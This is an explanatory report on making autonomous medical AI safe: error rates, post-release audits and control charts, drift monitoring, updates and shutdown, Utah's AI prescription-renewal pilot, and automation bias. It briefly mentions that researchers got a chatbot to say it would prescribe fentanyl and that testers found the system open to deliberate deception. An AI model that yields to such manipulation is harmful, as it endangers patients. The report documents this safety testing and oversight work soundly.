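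Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. They found that the clinics struggled to produce photographs of the quality the software required. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reported that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% for a study in Thailand.

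Patients whose photographs the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they had to refer patients whose photographs they thought looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing the pictures. Slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic, patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the staff could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

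The nurses may have been right about many of these patients. But in Karlsburg, patients without a result were more likely to have retinopathy than those with one, so a clinic can't safely assume that a rejected photograph belongs to a healthy person. Google's team considered both training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images better.

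The burden on specialists could also be large. Thailand's goal was to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If a fifth of them got no result, 540,000 people would need an appointment, or 2,700 a year for each of the 200 specialists. In a later Thai trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 31.5% of the 7,651 patients received a referral because of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. Specialists checked every image in that trial as a safety measure, so it didn't test what would happen if the software acted alone.

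Declining a case can lead to more missed disease than making an unreliable diagnosis. Suppose that software finds 75% of disease in poor photographs, and that 60% of patients attend an appointment after hearing that they may have an eye disease. If the software reads the poor photographs, 45% of the diseased patients reach a specialist. If it declines them all, and fewer than 45% of patients travel to another clinic because a photograph was blurred, the clinic would have found more disease by letting the software read them, although some patients would then have gone home with a false all-clear.

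## Finding errors after release

Testing and abstention reduce the number of errors that reach patients, but some will get through, and the hospital has to find them. This is hardest when the system wrongly clears a patient, because no clinician reads the film and nobody learns of the mistake until the disease causes symptoms or another examination finds it.

How long it takes to discover a missed diagnosis depends on the disease. A missed collapsed lung may bring the patient back within hours, but a small lung cancer may go unnoticed for years.

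Accuracy can also drift, or worsen over time, as patients or equipment change, even if the software stays the same. Brady and colleagues therefore want hospitals to keep monitoring AI tools after introducing them, and consider this more important for autonomous systems.

### What the flagged patients can't reveal

Specialists examine the patients whom a screening system flags, so a clinic steadily learns those patients' true diagnoses. Judging the system by these diagnoses can be badly misleading.

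The imaginary programme introduced at the start screens 10,000 people with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Suppose a new camera lowers the sensitivity to 60%. The last column shows a different change, in which the software works as well as before but fewer people have the disease.

| | Before | Sensitivity falls to 60% | Prevalence falls from 10% to 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,533 |
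| Flagged patients who have the disease | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Share of flagged patients who have it | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| Misses | 100 | 400 | 67 |

The clinic sees only the first three rows, where the two changes look almost the same, even though one quadrupled the misses and the other reduced them by a third. If the clinic assumes that everyone the system cleared is healthy, it will calculate a sensitivity of 100% in all three columns.

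The remedy is to examine some of the cleared patients, chosen at random. If specialists examine $n$ of the $N$ cleared patients and find disease in $m$ of them, the estimated sensitivity is:

$$\text{sensitivity}\approx\frac{\text{confirmed cases among the flagged}}{\text{confirmed cases among the flagged}+N\times\frac{m}{n}}$$

With the faulty camera, the system clears 8,500 people. Suppose the clinic examines 500 of them and finds 24 with the disease. That implies about 408 misses in total and a sensitivity of about 60%. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 50% to 70%, but the clinic would know that something had gone wrong.

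### How much a random audit finds

An audit is a random examination of cleared cases. It is the most direct way to find misses, but it is slow when misses are rare.

Suppose software clears 200 chest X-rays a day, and 0.1% of the cleared films show disease that it missed. That is one patient every five days. Then the rate rises to 0.3%. A hospital radiologist rereads a random 5% of the cleared films, or 10 a day, and never makes a mistake.

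She finds a miss every 100 days on average before the change and every 33 days afterwards. In the first 100 days after the change, the software misses disease in 60 patients, 40 more than it would have before, and the audit finds about three of them. There is a 5% chance that it finds none. Even if she finds three, the hospital can't be sure that anything has changed, because there was an 8% chance of finding three or more at the old rate.

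Real auditors also overlook disease. In the Siemens study described earlier, the hospital's written reports had mentioned only 52% of lung lesions. An auditor who did no better would find a miss every 64 days instead of every 33. She could also wrongly call healthy films abnormal. If she did this with 1% of them, 100 days of auditing would produce about 10 false alarms alongside the three real misses, so someone would have to check each case with a CT scan or another test.

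The hospital can make the audit more efficient by choosing films that the software is more likely to have misread. Suppose the fifth of cleared films with the highest abnormality scores contains 80% of the misses. If the radiologist takes all 10 of her daily films from that group, she finds a miss every 8 days. But she will never find a miss outside that group, such as a collapsed lung that the software scored as perfectly normal. As a compromise, she can take eight films from the high-scoring group and two from the rest. She then reads one film in 5 from the first group and one in 80 from the second, so the hospital estimates the total by counting each miss she finds in the first group as 5 and each miss in the second as 80.

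Audits take much more time for systems that write text. Auditing ten breast cancer treatment plans a day would keep two oncologists busy full-time if they worked at the speed of the oncologist who checked the plans. Prescriptions for acne cream are quicker to check. In the second stage of Utah's pilot, the physician's retrospective review is in effect an audit of every case.

### Control charts

A control chart helps the hospital decide when a few scattered misses add up to a real change. One common kind is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which keeps a running score $S$ and updates it after each audited film:

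$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+w_t)$$

$$w_t=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if film } t \text{ is a miss}\\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_0$ is the normal rate of misses (0.1%) and $p_1$ is the rate the hospital wants to detect (0.3%). Each miss adds about 1.1 to the score and each correctly cleared film subtracts 0.002. After a single miss, the score takes 55 days without another miss to return to zero. The score can't go below zero, because a long run without misses would otherwise push it so low that a later fault could go unnoticed.

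Suppose the hospital investigates when the score reaches 2.2, which takes at least three misses fairly close together. The table shows how this chart performs on average if the radiologist reads more films.

| Share of cleared films audited | Films read per day | Time to detect the rise to 0.3% | Patients missed by then | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 135 days | 81 | 1,150 days |
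| 20% | 40 | 34 days | 20 | 290 days |
| 100% | 200 | 7 days | 4 | 58 days |

Each audit takes about 1,350 films to detect the rise, and the hospital can choose only how quickly to read them. If it reads them all, it loses most of the labour savings expected from the software.

A worse fault triggers the alarm sooner, but the software still misses nearly as many patients first. A 5% audit finds one miss in 20, so an alarm that requires three findings comes after about 60 missed patients on average, even if the software starts missing several a day.

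Hospitals that run the same version can also pool their audits. Twenty hospitals that each read 10 films a day would together read 1,350 in about a week. Pooling works well for detecting a fault in the software but poorly for detecting a fault at one site. If the error rate is 0.3% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other 19, the pooled rate is 0.11%, too small a difference to notice. Each hospital therefore needs its own chart as well.

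Little of this infrastructure exists yet. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the FDA asked the public in September 2025 for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment. In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system. ECRI plans to analyse 12 months of data from American hospitals, test some devices itself and publish the results. It will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon. Scott Lucas, an ECRI vice-president, said hospitals tell the organisation that they have no consistent way to know whether their AI tools work as intended.

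### Watching the inputs and outputs

A hospital can check whether its X-rays have changed without knowing anyone's diagnosis. It compares recent films with older ones on features such as brightness, the patient's age or the software's abnormality score. A standard tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x\,\big|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\big|$$

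$F(x)$ is the share of films with a brightness of at most $x$, and $D$ is the largest gap between $F(x)$ for the old films and $F(x)$ for the new ones. If 30% of the old films and 45% of the new ones fall below some brightness, $D$ is at least 0.15. With 500 films in each group, chance alone produces a $D$ above about 0.10 in only 1 of 100 comparisons. A busy hospital could therefore detect a new scanner within a day or two, long before an audit found anything.

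However, a change in the inputs may be harmless, as it was for some tasks in the COVID-19 case study described earlier. Monitoring many features also increases the number of false alarms. If a hospital runs 50 independent tests a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one on about 40% of days, and staff may soon stop investigating them.

A harmful change can also be too small to detect from the share of films the software clears. Suppose the software in the worked example examines 500 films a day and clears 200, or 40%. If its rate of misses triples, it clears 0.4 more diseased films a day, which raises the share it clears to 40.08%. Distinguishing that increase from ordinary variation would take about 1.5 million films, or eight years. Testing the individual images might work better, but only if whatever caused the extra misses also visibly changed the images.

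Statistical tests of the inputs are most useful for showing when to check more closely for errors. If the brightness of the films suddenly changes, the hospital could double its audit for a month and ask whether anyone has replaced a machine.

### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

The software's own probabilities offer another shortcut. If they are well calibrated, the expected number of misses is the sum of the probabilities of disease for the patients it cleared:

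$$\text{expected misses}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cleared}} s_i$$

If the 200 films cleared on one day have an average miss probability of 0.1%, the hospital should expect 0.2 misses. The hospital can calculate this immediately with no extra work. The calculation detects some problems, such as an influx of ambiguous cases, because those cases have higher miss probabilities.

Estimating the miss rate from the software's own probabilities fails when those probabilities are poorly calibrated. If a new scanner doesn't show small tumours, the software may give each affected patient a 0.1% probability of having one, just as it would a healthy person. The true miss rate could then triple while the estimate stayed the same. New faults tend to disturb the calibration as well as the answers, so the method is least reliable after a new fault appears, when the hospital most needs it.

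A second AI system could instead check the first one's work. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that has long supported this idea, the FDA asks in its discussion paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Innolitics suggests having human experts label, say, 1,000 reports and training a language model on those labels to judge the rest. It also describes having engineers and radiologists check that they agree with such a model's judgments more than 95% of the time.

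That standard may not be enough for rare errors. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of reports and the software is wrong about 0.3%. Among 10,000 all-clears, the judge would raise about 500 false alarms and find at most 30 real misses. Radiologists could read those 530 films much faster than all 10,000, so the judge would still be useful for choosing which films to audit. But it might make the same mistakes as the software, especially if both use the same foundation model, so the hospital would still need a random audit to find the misses that both overlooked.

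### Following patients through later records

A hospital can also link the cleared films to later records, such as admissions or a cancer registry, and look for patients who turned out to have the disease. This covers everyone the software cleared, so it can find rare misses that an audit would not. It also shows which misses led to serious illness.

The main drawback is the wait. The English mammography study of CoDoC counted cancers found up to 39 months after the mammogram. By the time a hospital had three years of records on one version of the software, it might have stopped using that version.

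The delay can also make recent performance look better than it was. Suppose 20% of missed cancers are found within six months and 60% within two years. If the software misses 60 cancers in a period, the hospital will know about 12 of them after six months and 36 after two years. A graph of known misses by date of film will therefore slope downwards even if the software has not improved. The hospital can correct for this by dividing the 12 known misses by 20%, which gives 60, but only if missed cancers are being found as quickly as in the past.

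Some missed diagnoses never appear in the records. The patient may go to a hospital outside the linked system or may never be tested. The misses that appear quickly are more likely to be aggressive disease, so they are not representative of the rest.

A later cancer diagnosis doesn't prove that the software made a mistake on the earlier film, because the tumour may have started growing afterwards. A radiologist has to look at the old film again to check, but a faint shadow is easier to see when you already know where the tumour is. A fairer method is to mix the film with others from patients who stayed healthy and not tell the radiologist which is which.

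### What recalls and incident reports show

Most public information about faulty AI devices comes from recalls and from reports of harm sent to the FDA. A research letter in JAMA Health Forum linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Such early recalls suggest that many of the faults were present at release and that more testing might have found them. But a recall can mean a software correction as well as removal from the market, so the number of recalls doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

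In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a system that helps surgeons navigate during sinus operations. The FDA had received reports of malfunctions and injuries involving the device. The reports are unverified, and no one can tell from them whether the AI caused any particular injury, since surgery can go wrong without it. To judge whether the device is dangerous, one would need to know how many operations used it and how often similar injuries happen in operations without it.

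Very little of this concerns autonomous systems. TruDi is assistive, because a surgeon sees its output and decides what to do. So are most of the more than 1,600 AI devices that the FDA has authorised. Surgical injuries are also likely to be noticed, because a surgeon is present and the patient usually becomes ill soon afterwards. When software wrongly clears an X-ray without human review, nobody is there to report the error. If the patient's cancer appears two years later, she and her new doctor may not know that software read the X-ray. A lack of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that an autonomous device is safe.

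### Morbidity and mortality reviews for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them without blaming individuals. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for AI. It argues that monitoring can reveal a fall in accuracy but rarely explains a particular failure, and that ordinary incident reports often lack essential details, such as what the user typed or which version of the model was running.

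The process has five steps:

1. Someone detects an error or a near-miss.
2. A clinician fills in a standard form, which includes what the AI system produced and what a safe output would have been.
3. Staff preserve the evidence, such as the prompt, the model version and any logs.
4. A group that includes clinicians, patient-safety staff and computing specialists reviews the case.
5. The group assigns a correction to a named person with a deadline, and follows it up.

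The reviewers classify each case by its trigger, the mechanism of the failure, its effect on care and the corrective action. For example, an older patient on the blood thinner warfarin needs an antibiotic for a urinary infection (the trigger). The AI system fails to detect that one antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect (the mechanism) and recommends it. If the clinician accepts the advice, the patient may bleed (the effect on care). The corrective action is an automatic check for that combination, with a pharmacist to review high-risk prescriptions.

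Several of the examples use fixed checks of this kind. These checks are attractive because the hospital can test them completely, as the maker can test UpDoc's treatment rules.

Mui and colleagues tested the classification on five such examples, all hypothetical. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. People who had not helped design the scheme might agree less often. The test therefore mostly shows that the scheme is usable, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces errors.

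The proposal covers AI tools that clinicians and care teams use, and much of it is about how a person interpreted the output. A hospital could adapt it fairly easily for an autonomous device. If the software wrongly cleared a film, the group would ask why it accepted the case and why the audit did not catch the error. Detecting the error in the first place is harder, and a review can't begin until someone has done so.

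### Updates and retesting

Once a maker knows about a fault, it can release a corrected version, but the new version may make new mistakes. Two versions of an image classifier are easy to compare. If the maker runs both on the same 10,000 stored films and they disagree about 80, a radiologist needs to read only those 80 to see whether the update has done more good than harm on the stored films.

Updates also make monitoring harder. If the maker replaces the software every month, a 5% audit covers only about 300 films from each version. The chart in the worked example needed about 1,350 films to detect a tripling of misses, so a faulty version would usually be replaced before the chart detected the fault.

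In the United States, a maker can agree certain changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the expected changes and how the maker will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. For generative AI, the FDA is considering options ranging from letting the maker document a change in its own quality records to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter.

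One option is to make each new version pass the tests that the original passed before release. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes this as re-benchmarking against the original thresholds. Keeping those thresholds limits how far performance can decline over many updates. If each version's sensitivity only had to be no more than one percentage point below that of the previous version, ten updates could reduce it from 90% to 80% without failing a test.

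If developers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same test cases, its score will rise more on those cases than on new ones. The maker needs some fresh cases for each round of testing, and some that the developers never see.

A product's maker may not know when a supplier changes the language model behind the product. Covington reports that the FDA is asking whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect such changes. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. It has also suggested rerunning a standard test every night. A single different answer to a stored image would reveal a change in a locked image classifier, but a language model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the maker would have to run each question many times to detect a new model.

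A nightly test of this kind can detect a new model within a day. It needs to be paired with a sample of real conversations, because it can't show that patients have started asking different questions.

The FDA has also proposed a voluntary file in which a supplier could give the agency confidential information about its model, including a commitment to announce updates. The device's maker could then refer to the file in its own application. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that suppliers may have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A large supplier may earn very little from medical products, and a promise to keep an old version running for years would cost it money.

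### Can monitoring stand in for evidence before release?

This matters because the FDA is considering whether to accept less certainty about generative AI devices before their release in return for closer monitoring afterward.

Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring covers the patients who use the product and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells its services to device makers, and the article's author has campaigned for this change since 2024, but the argument has some merit. IDx-DR gave far fewer patients a result in Karlsburg than in its trial, and a free-text product could perform differently in use than in its trial in many more ways.

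Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. She says existing FDA guidance already allows data from after release to settle some remaining questions about a device, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data for this purpose. The agency may also need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring. Current quality rules require new checks when a device's design changes, but a generative AI device can get worse without any deliberate change. The FDA paper also doesn't explain how a maker should decide what performance is acceptable, so neither kind of testing has a clear pass mark.

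In the worked example, suppose the software had a miss rate of 0.3% from the start, when everyone expected 0.1%. Radiologists would need to read about 1,350 cleared films to discover this, whether before or after release. If they read stored films before release, no patient would be harmed. By the time a 5% audit found the fault after release, the software would already have missed disease in about 81 patients, 54 more than expected. There is therefore very little reason to wait until after release to look for this kind of fault.

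The case for waiting until after release is much stronger for faults that stored films can't reveal, such as those that depend on a hospital's own scanner or on how patients describe their symptoms, because makers have to learn about these partly from real use. A maker could still limit the harm by starting at a few sites and auditing nearly every case, then auditing less as evidence accumulates. Utah's acne pilot does this on a small scale.

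Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is asking how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they think makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Makers probably are best equipped to retest a tool after an update, but only the hospital has the later records that reveal a miss. A maker that searches hard for its own errors may also lose sales to one that doesn't. An independent auditor with access to the hospital's records would avoid that conflict of interest.

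### A pilot that releases devices first

The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. In its TEMPO pilot, the agency doesn't intend to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before release, for selected digital devices that treat chronic disease under a new Medicare payment scheme. In return, the makers must collect and report data from real use. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether these devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

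Four companies had joined the FDA's digital device pilot by 21 August 2026, and the agency plans to select up to 40 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*). Two of the first four products use generative AI. One, from Cadence Solutions, helps doctors and nurses adjust blood-pressure medication. The other, from Limbic, is a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. The voice agent is autonomous in the sense used here if no clinician reviews what it says before the patient hears it.

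This approach suits some of these products better than others. Blood pressure is easy to measure, so a run of bad advice about medication could show up within weeks. Dexcom's product uses glucose readings to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. As with any screening system, someone who gets a false negative may not be tested again for years, so the error could go unnoticed.

For the therapy agent, the main risk is missing data. Suppose 100 patients start using it, 60 are still answering its questionnaires three months later, and 45 of those feel better. The company could report that 75% of its users improved. If none of the other 40 improved, the true figure is 45%. Some of those 40 may have stopped answering because they were getting worse, and somebody would have to contact them to find out.

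## Limits on what the system may do, and human review as a safeguard

Monitoring often reveals an error only after it has affected several patients, so clinics also need to limit the harm an unforeseen error can do. They can restrict the software to a narrow intended use, let it act in only one direction, and allow only actions that people can reverse. They can add a second test or repeat the examination after a fixed interval. They also need to be able to switch the software off and have staff take over its work.

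### One missed patient

A hypothetical 58-year-old man has diabetes and moderate retinopathy. Software at his family doctor's office analyzes photographs of his retinas and wrongly clears him.

The intended use doesn't exclude him, because he is an adult with diabetes and no known eye disease. A narrow intended use excludes only the kinds of patients someone foresaw a problem with, and only if the staff check. For example, if his sight were already blurred, he should see a specialist instead, but someone would have to ask him.

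The software can refer patients or send them home, but it can't treat anyone. This limit stops a false alarm from leading straight to laser surgery, since a specialist examines the patient first. The limit doesn't help this man, because sending him home was the mistake. Under a stricter rule, the software could add referrals but never replace an examination a patient would otherwise have had. A miss would then leave him no worse off than if the clinic had no software, but the clinic wouldn't save any specialist time.

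The clinic could reverse the decision with one phone call. But nobody has a reason to call him, and by the time somebody does, some of the damage to his sight may be permanent.

A second test might find the disease in patients the system cleared, but the clinic sends only flagged patients to a specialist. Testing the cleared patients too would cost more, and would work best if the second test used different information, as the retinal scans in the IDx-DR trial did.

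If the software misses a patient's disease, the next chance to catch it is the twelve-month recall. Suppose the software screens 1,000 people with the disease and misses 130, about the same share as in the IDx-DR trial. If 70% of those 130 come back a year later and the software then finds the disease in 60% of them, about 75 people still won't know they have it.

### Switching the software off

If the clinic discovers a fault, it can stop using the software. That protects future patients, but helps the man with retinopathy only if the clinic also contacts the people the software has already cleared. The clinic therefore needs to keep their photographs and a record of which software version examined each photograph.

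Someone must also have the authority to stop the software. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) that named people at each hospital be able to pause an AI tool, and that they order a new audit after any safety signal or major version change.

The work still has to be done after the software stops. Suppose a hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a day, the software clears 200 of them, and the hospital has kept enough radiologists to read 320. If it switches the software off for ten working days, 180 films go unread each day and the backlog reaches 1,800. Once the software is back on, the radiologists can read only 20 extra films a day, so they need another 90 working days to catch up. Some of the patients in the backlog will have cancer, so the hospital may hesitate to switch the software off.

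A partial shutdown is easier to manage. If the fault affects only one scanner, which produces 20 of the 200 films the software clears each day, the radiologists can read those 20 films immediately.

An executive at Intermountain Health, a hospital group in Utah, expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to have retired by 2035, and called AI a bridge to a new model of care, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). If his forecast is right, the hospitals that most want AI may not have enough clinicians to take over when it fails.

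### Staged release in Utah

Utah has built several of these limits into a pilot that lets AI renew prescriptions. A clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the software decides only whether to renew the prescription.

Doctronic, a New York start-up, supplies the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

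The pilot covers 190 commonly prescribed drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. They include lisinopril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and several contraceptives. Some drugs on the list carry serious risks. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, can itself disturb the heart's rhythm.

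A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves his or her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system compares the label with Surescripts, an electronic network of prescription records.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.
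5. The pharmacist receives an approved renewal with a notice that it came from an AI system.

The system must refer a patient if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It must also refer cases that fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

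Fixed limits can hold even when a language model makes an error. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers got a different Doctronic chatbot to say it would prescribe fentanyl. According to Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, it never did, because the system blocks requests for opioids.

The agreement reduces the amount of human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
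|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The system would become autonomous at patient 251. (Becker's Hospital Review describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a good deal stricter than the agreement.)

Two hundred and fifty patients is a small sample for 190 drugs. If 1 request in 500 is for a particular drug, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 250 is for that drug. Even for the system as a whole, 250 renewals without a dangerous error would be consistent with a dangerous-error rate as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three. Another 1,000 without one would lower that limit to about 0.24%, but physicians would check those only after the pharmacy had the prescription.

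Sampling in phase 3 would find rare errors slowly. If the system handled 2,000 renewals a month and made a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000, it would make two such errors a month. On average, a 5% sample would include one every ten months, and a 10% sample one every five months.

### What Utah has reported

After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as minor or, at most, moderate. Outside testers had found that the system may be vulnerable to users who deliberately try to mislead it. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

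TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state later released for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

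Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the system would have approved about 65 that a physician wanted to know more about. In phase 2, those 65 renewals would go to the pharmacy before any physician could ask. Many of them might be harmless, but the figure shows that the reviewers were not simply approving everything.

The 91% is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they couldn't notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. They also reviewed decisions the system had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree.

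### Doctors' objections

Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about the pilot only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects or new interactions. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

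Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to judge whether the drug caused it. The system also can't examine anyone. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, although a pharmacist can.

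State officials refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that Doctronic had to report monthly, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They also said that Doctronic must show that it is consistently safe before phase 2 can begin, so reaching 250 patients alone isn't enough.

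Much of this dispute depends on what happens at an ordinary renewal. The board describes a careful reassessment, while Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If the board is right, the pilot could remove a valuable check, but if Doctronic is right, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement even though it can't take a blood pressure. To find out, the state would need to compare the system with ordinary renewals, including how many patients run out of medicine while they wait. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) does consider the gap in information, examining whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider.

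In October 2026 a physician still had to approve every prescription renewal, as Origo reported, although early headlines had described the system as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The results so far therefore come from an assistive system. The agreement, signed in October 2025, lasted 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more, so the pilot needed that extension to continue beyond late October 2026.

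Utah has approved similar pilots. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), one of them, from August AI, also renews existing prescriptions, and clinicians will again start by reviewing renewals before they are issued, then review them only afterwards in later phases. The state has also brought in outside evaluators, KPCW reports.

### When the clinician and the software miss the same patients

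The protection a physician's review adds depends on how often she would catch the software's mistakes. Suppose the software misses 5% of diseased patients, the physician misses 10%, and the clinic refers a patient if either finds disease. Of 1,000 diseased patients, the software misses 50. If the physician's errors are independent of the software's, she also misses 5 of those 50. Removing her would then increase the number of missed patients from 5 to 50.

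But the patients whom the software misses may be harder to diagnose than most. If the clinician also misses half of them, both miss the same 25 patients, or 2.5%. Removing her then doubles the number of missed patients, from 25 to 50, instead of multiplying it by ten.

In general, if the software misses a share $a$ of diseased patients and the clinician misses a share $b$, the share missed by both is:

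$$P(\text{both miss})=ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With $a=0.05$ and $b=0.10$, a correlation of only 0.31 raises the shared misses from 0.5% to 2.5%.

The number of patients the clinic misses also depends on its rule for disagreements between the clinician and the software. If the clinician has the final say and always follows her own judgment, the clinic misses 100 patients, however good the software is. Letting the software decide alone would halve that number.

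Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure these shared errors before they adopt a language model. A clinician first diagnoses each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives a locked version of the model the same information and compares both answers with a reference standard. Their worked example, which uses invented figures, has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
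|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, but both are wrong in 15. Overall accuracy does not measure this overlap, so two models that are each right 90% of the time could share very different numbers of errors with the hospital's clinicians.

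The audit is sound in principle but needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the rate of shared errors exceeds 1.2 times the rate expected if the clinician's and the model's errors were independent. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold. They calculate that a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases, let alone repeat this after each update.

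The paper reports no results from an actual hospital, and its authors know of no hospital that has published such a four-way count for its own clinicians and a language model. The paper cites evidence that in screening mammography, lesions that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for AI. But it also cites a study of 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from one another's. A physician may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model would be.

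### Automation bias

A clinician's errors can become less independent of the software's errors once she sees its answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Brady and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something the software missed, from errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong answer despite evidence against it. They warn that tired or overworked radiologists may be more prone to this bias.

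Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

Wrong advice from an AI can make a doctor a weaker safeguard even if the AI improves her average accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases. She is right in 85% when the AI advises her correctly and in 59% when it advises her wrongly. If the AI is right 90% of the time, her overall accuracy rises to about 82%. But the AI is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and she now gets only 59 of those right instead of 75. A hospital that measured only her average accuracy would see an improvement and might not realise that she was catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

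One remedy is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. It also helps if the model answers without seeing the clinician's diagnosis. In a small sample of 58 cases from another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

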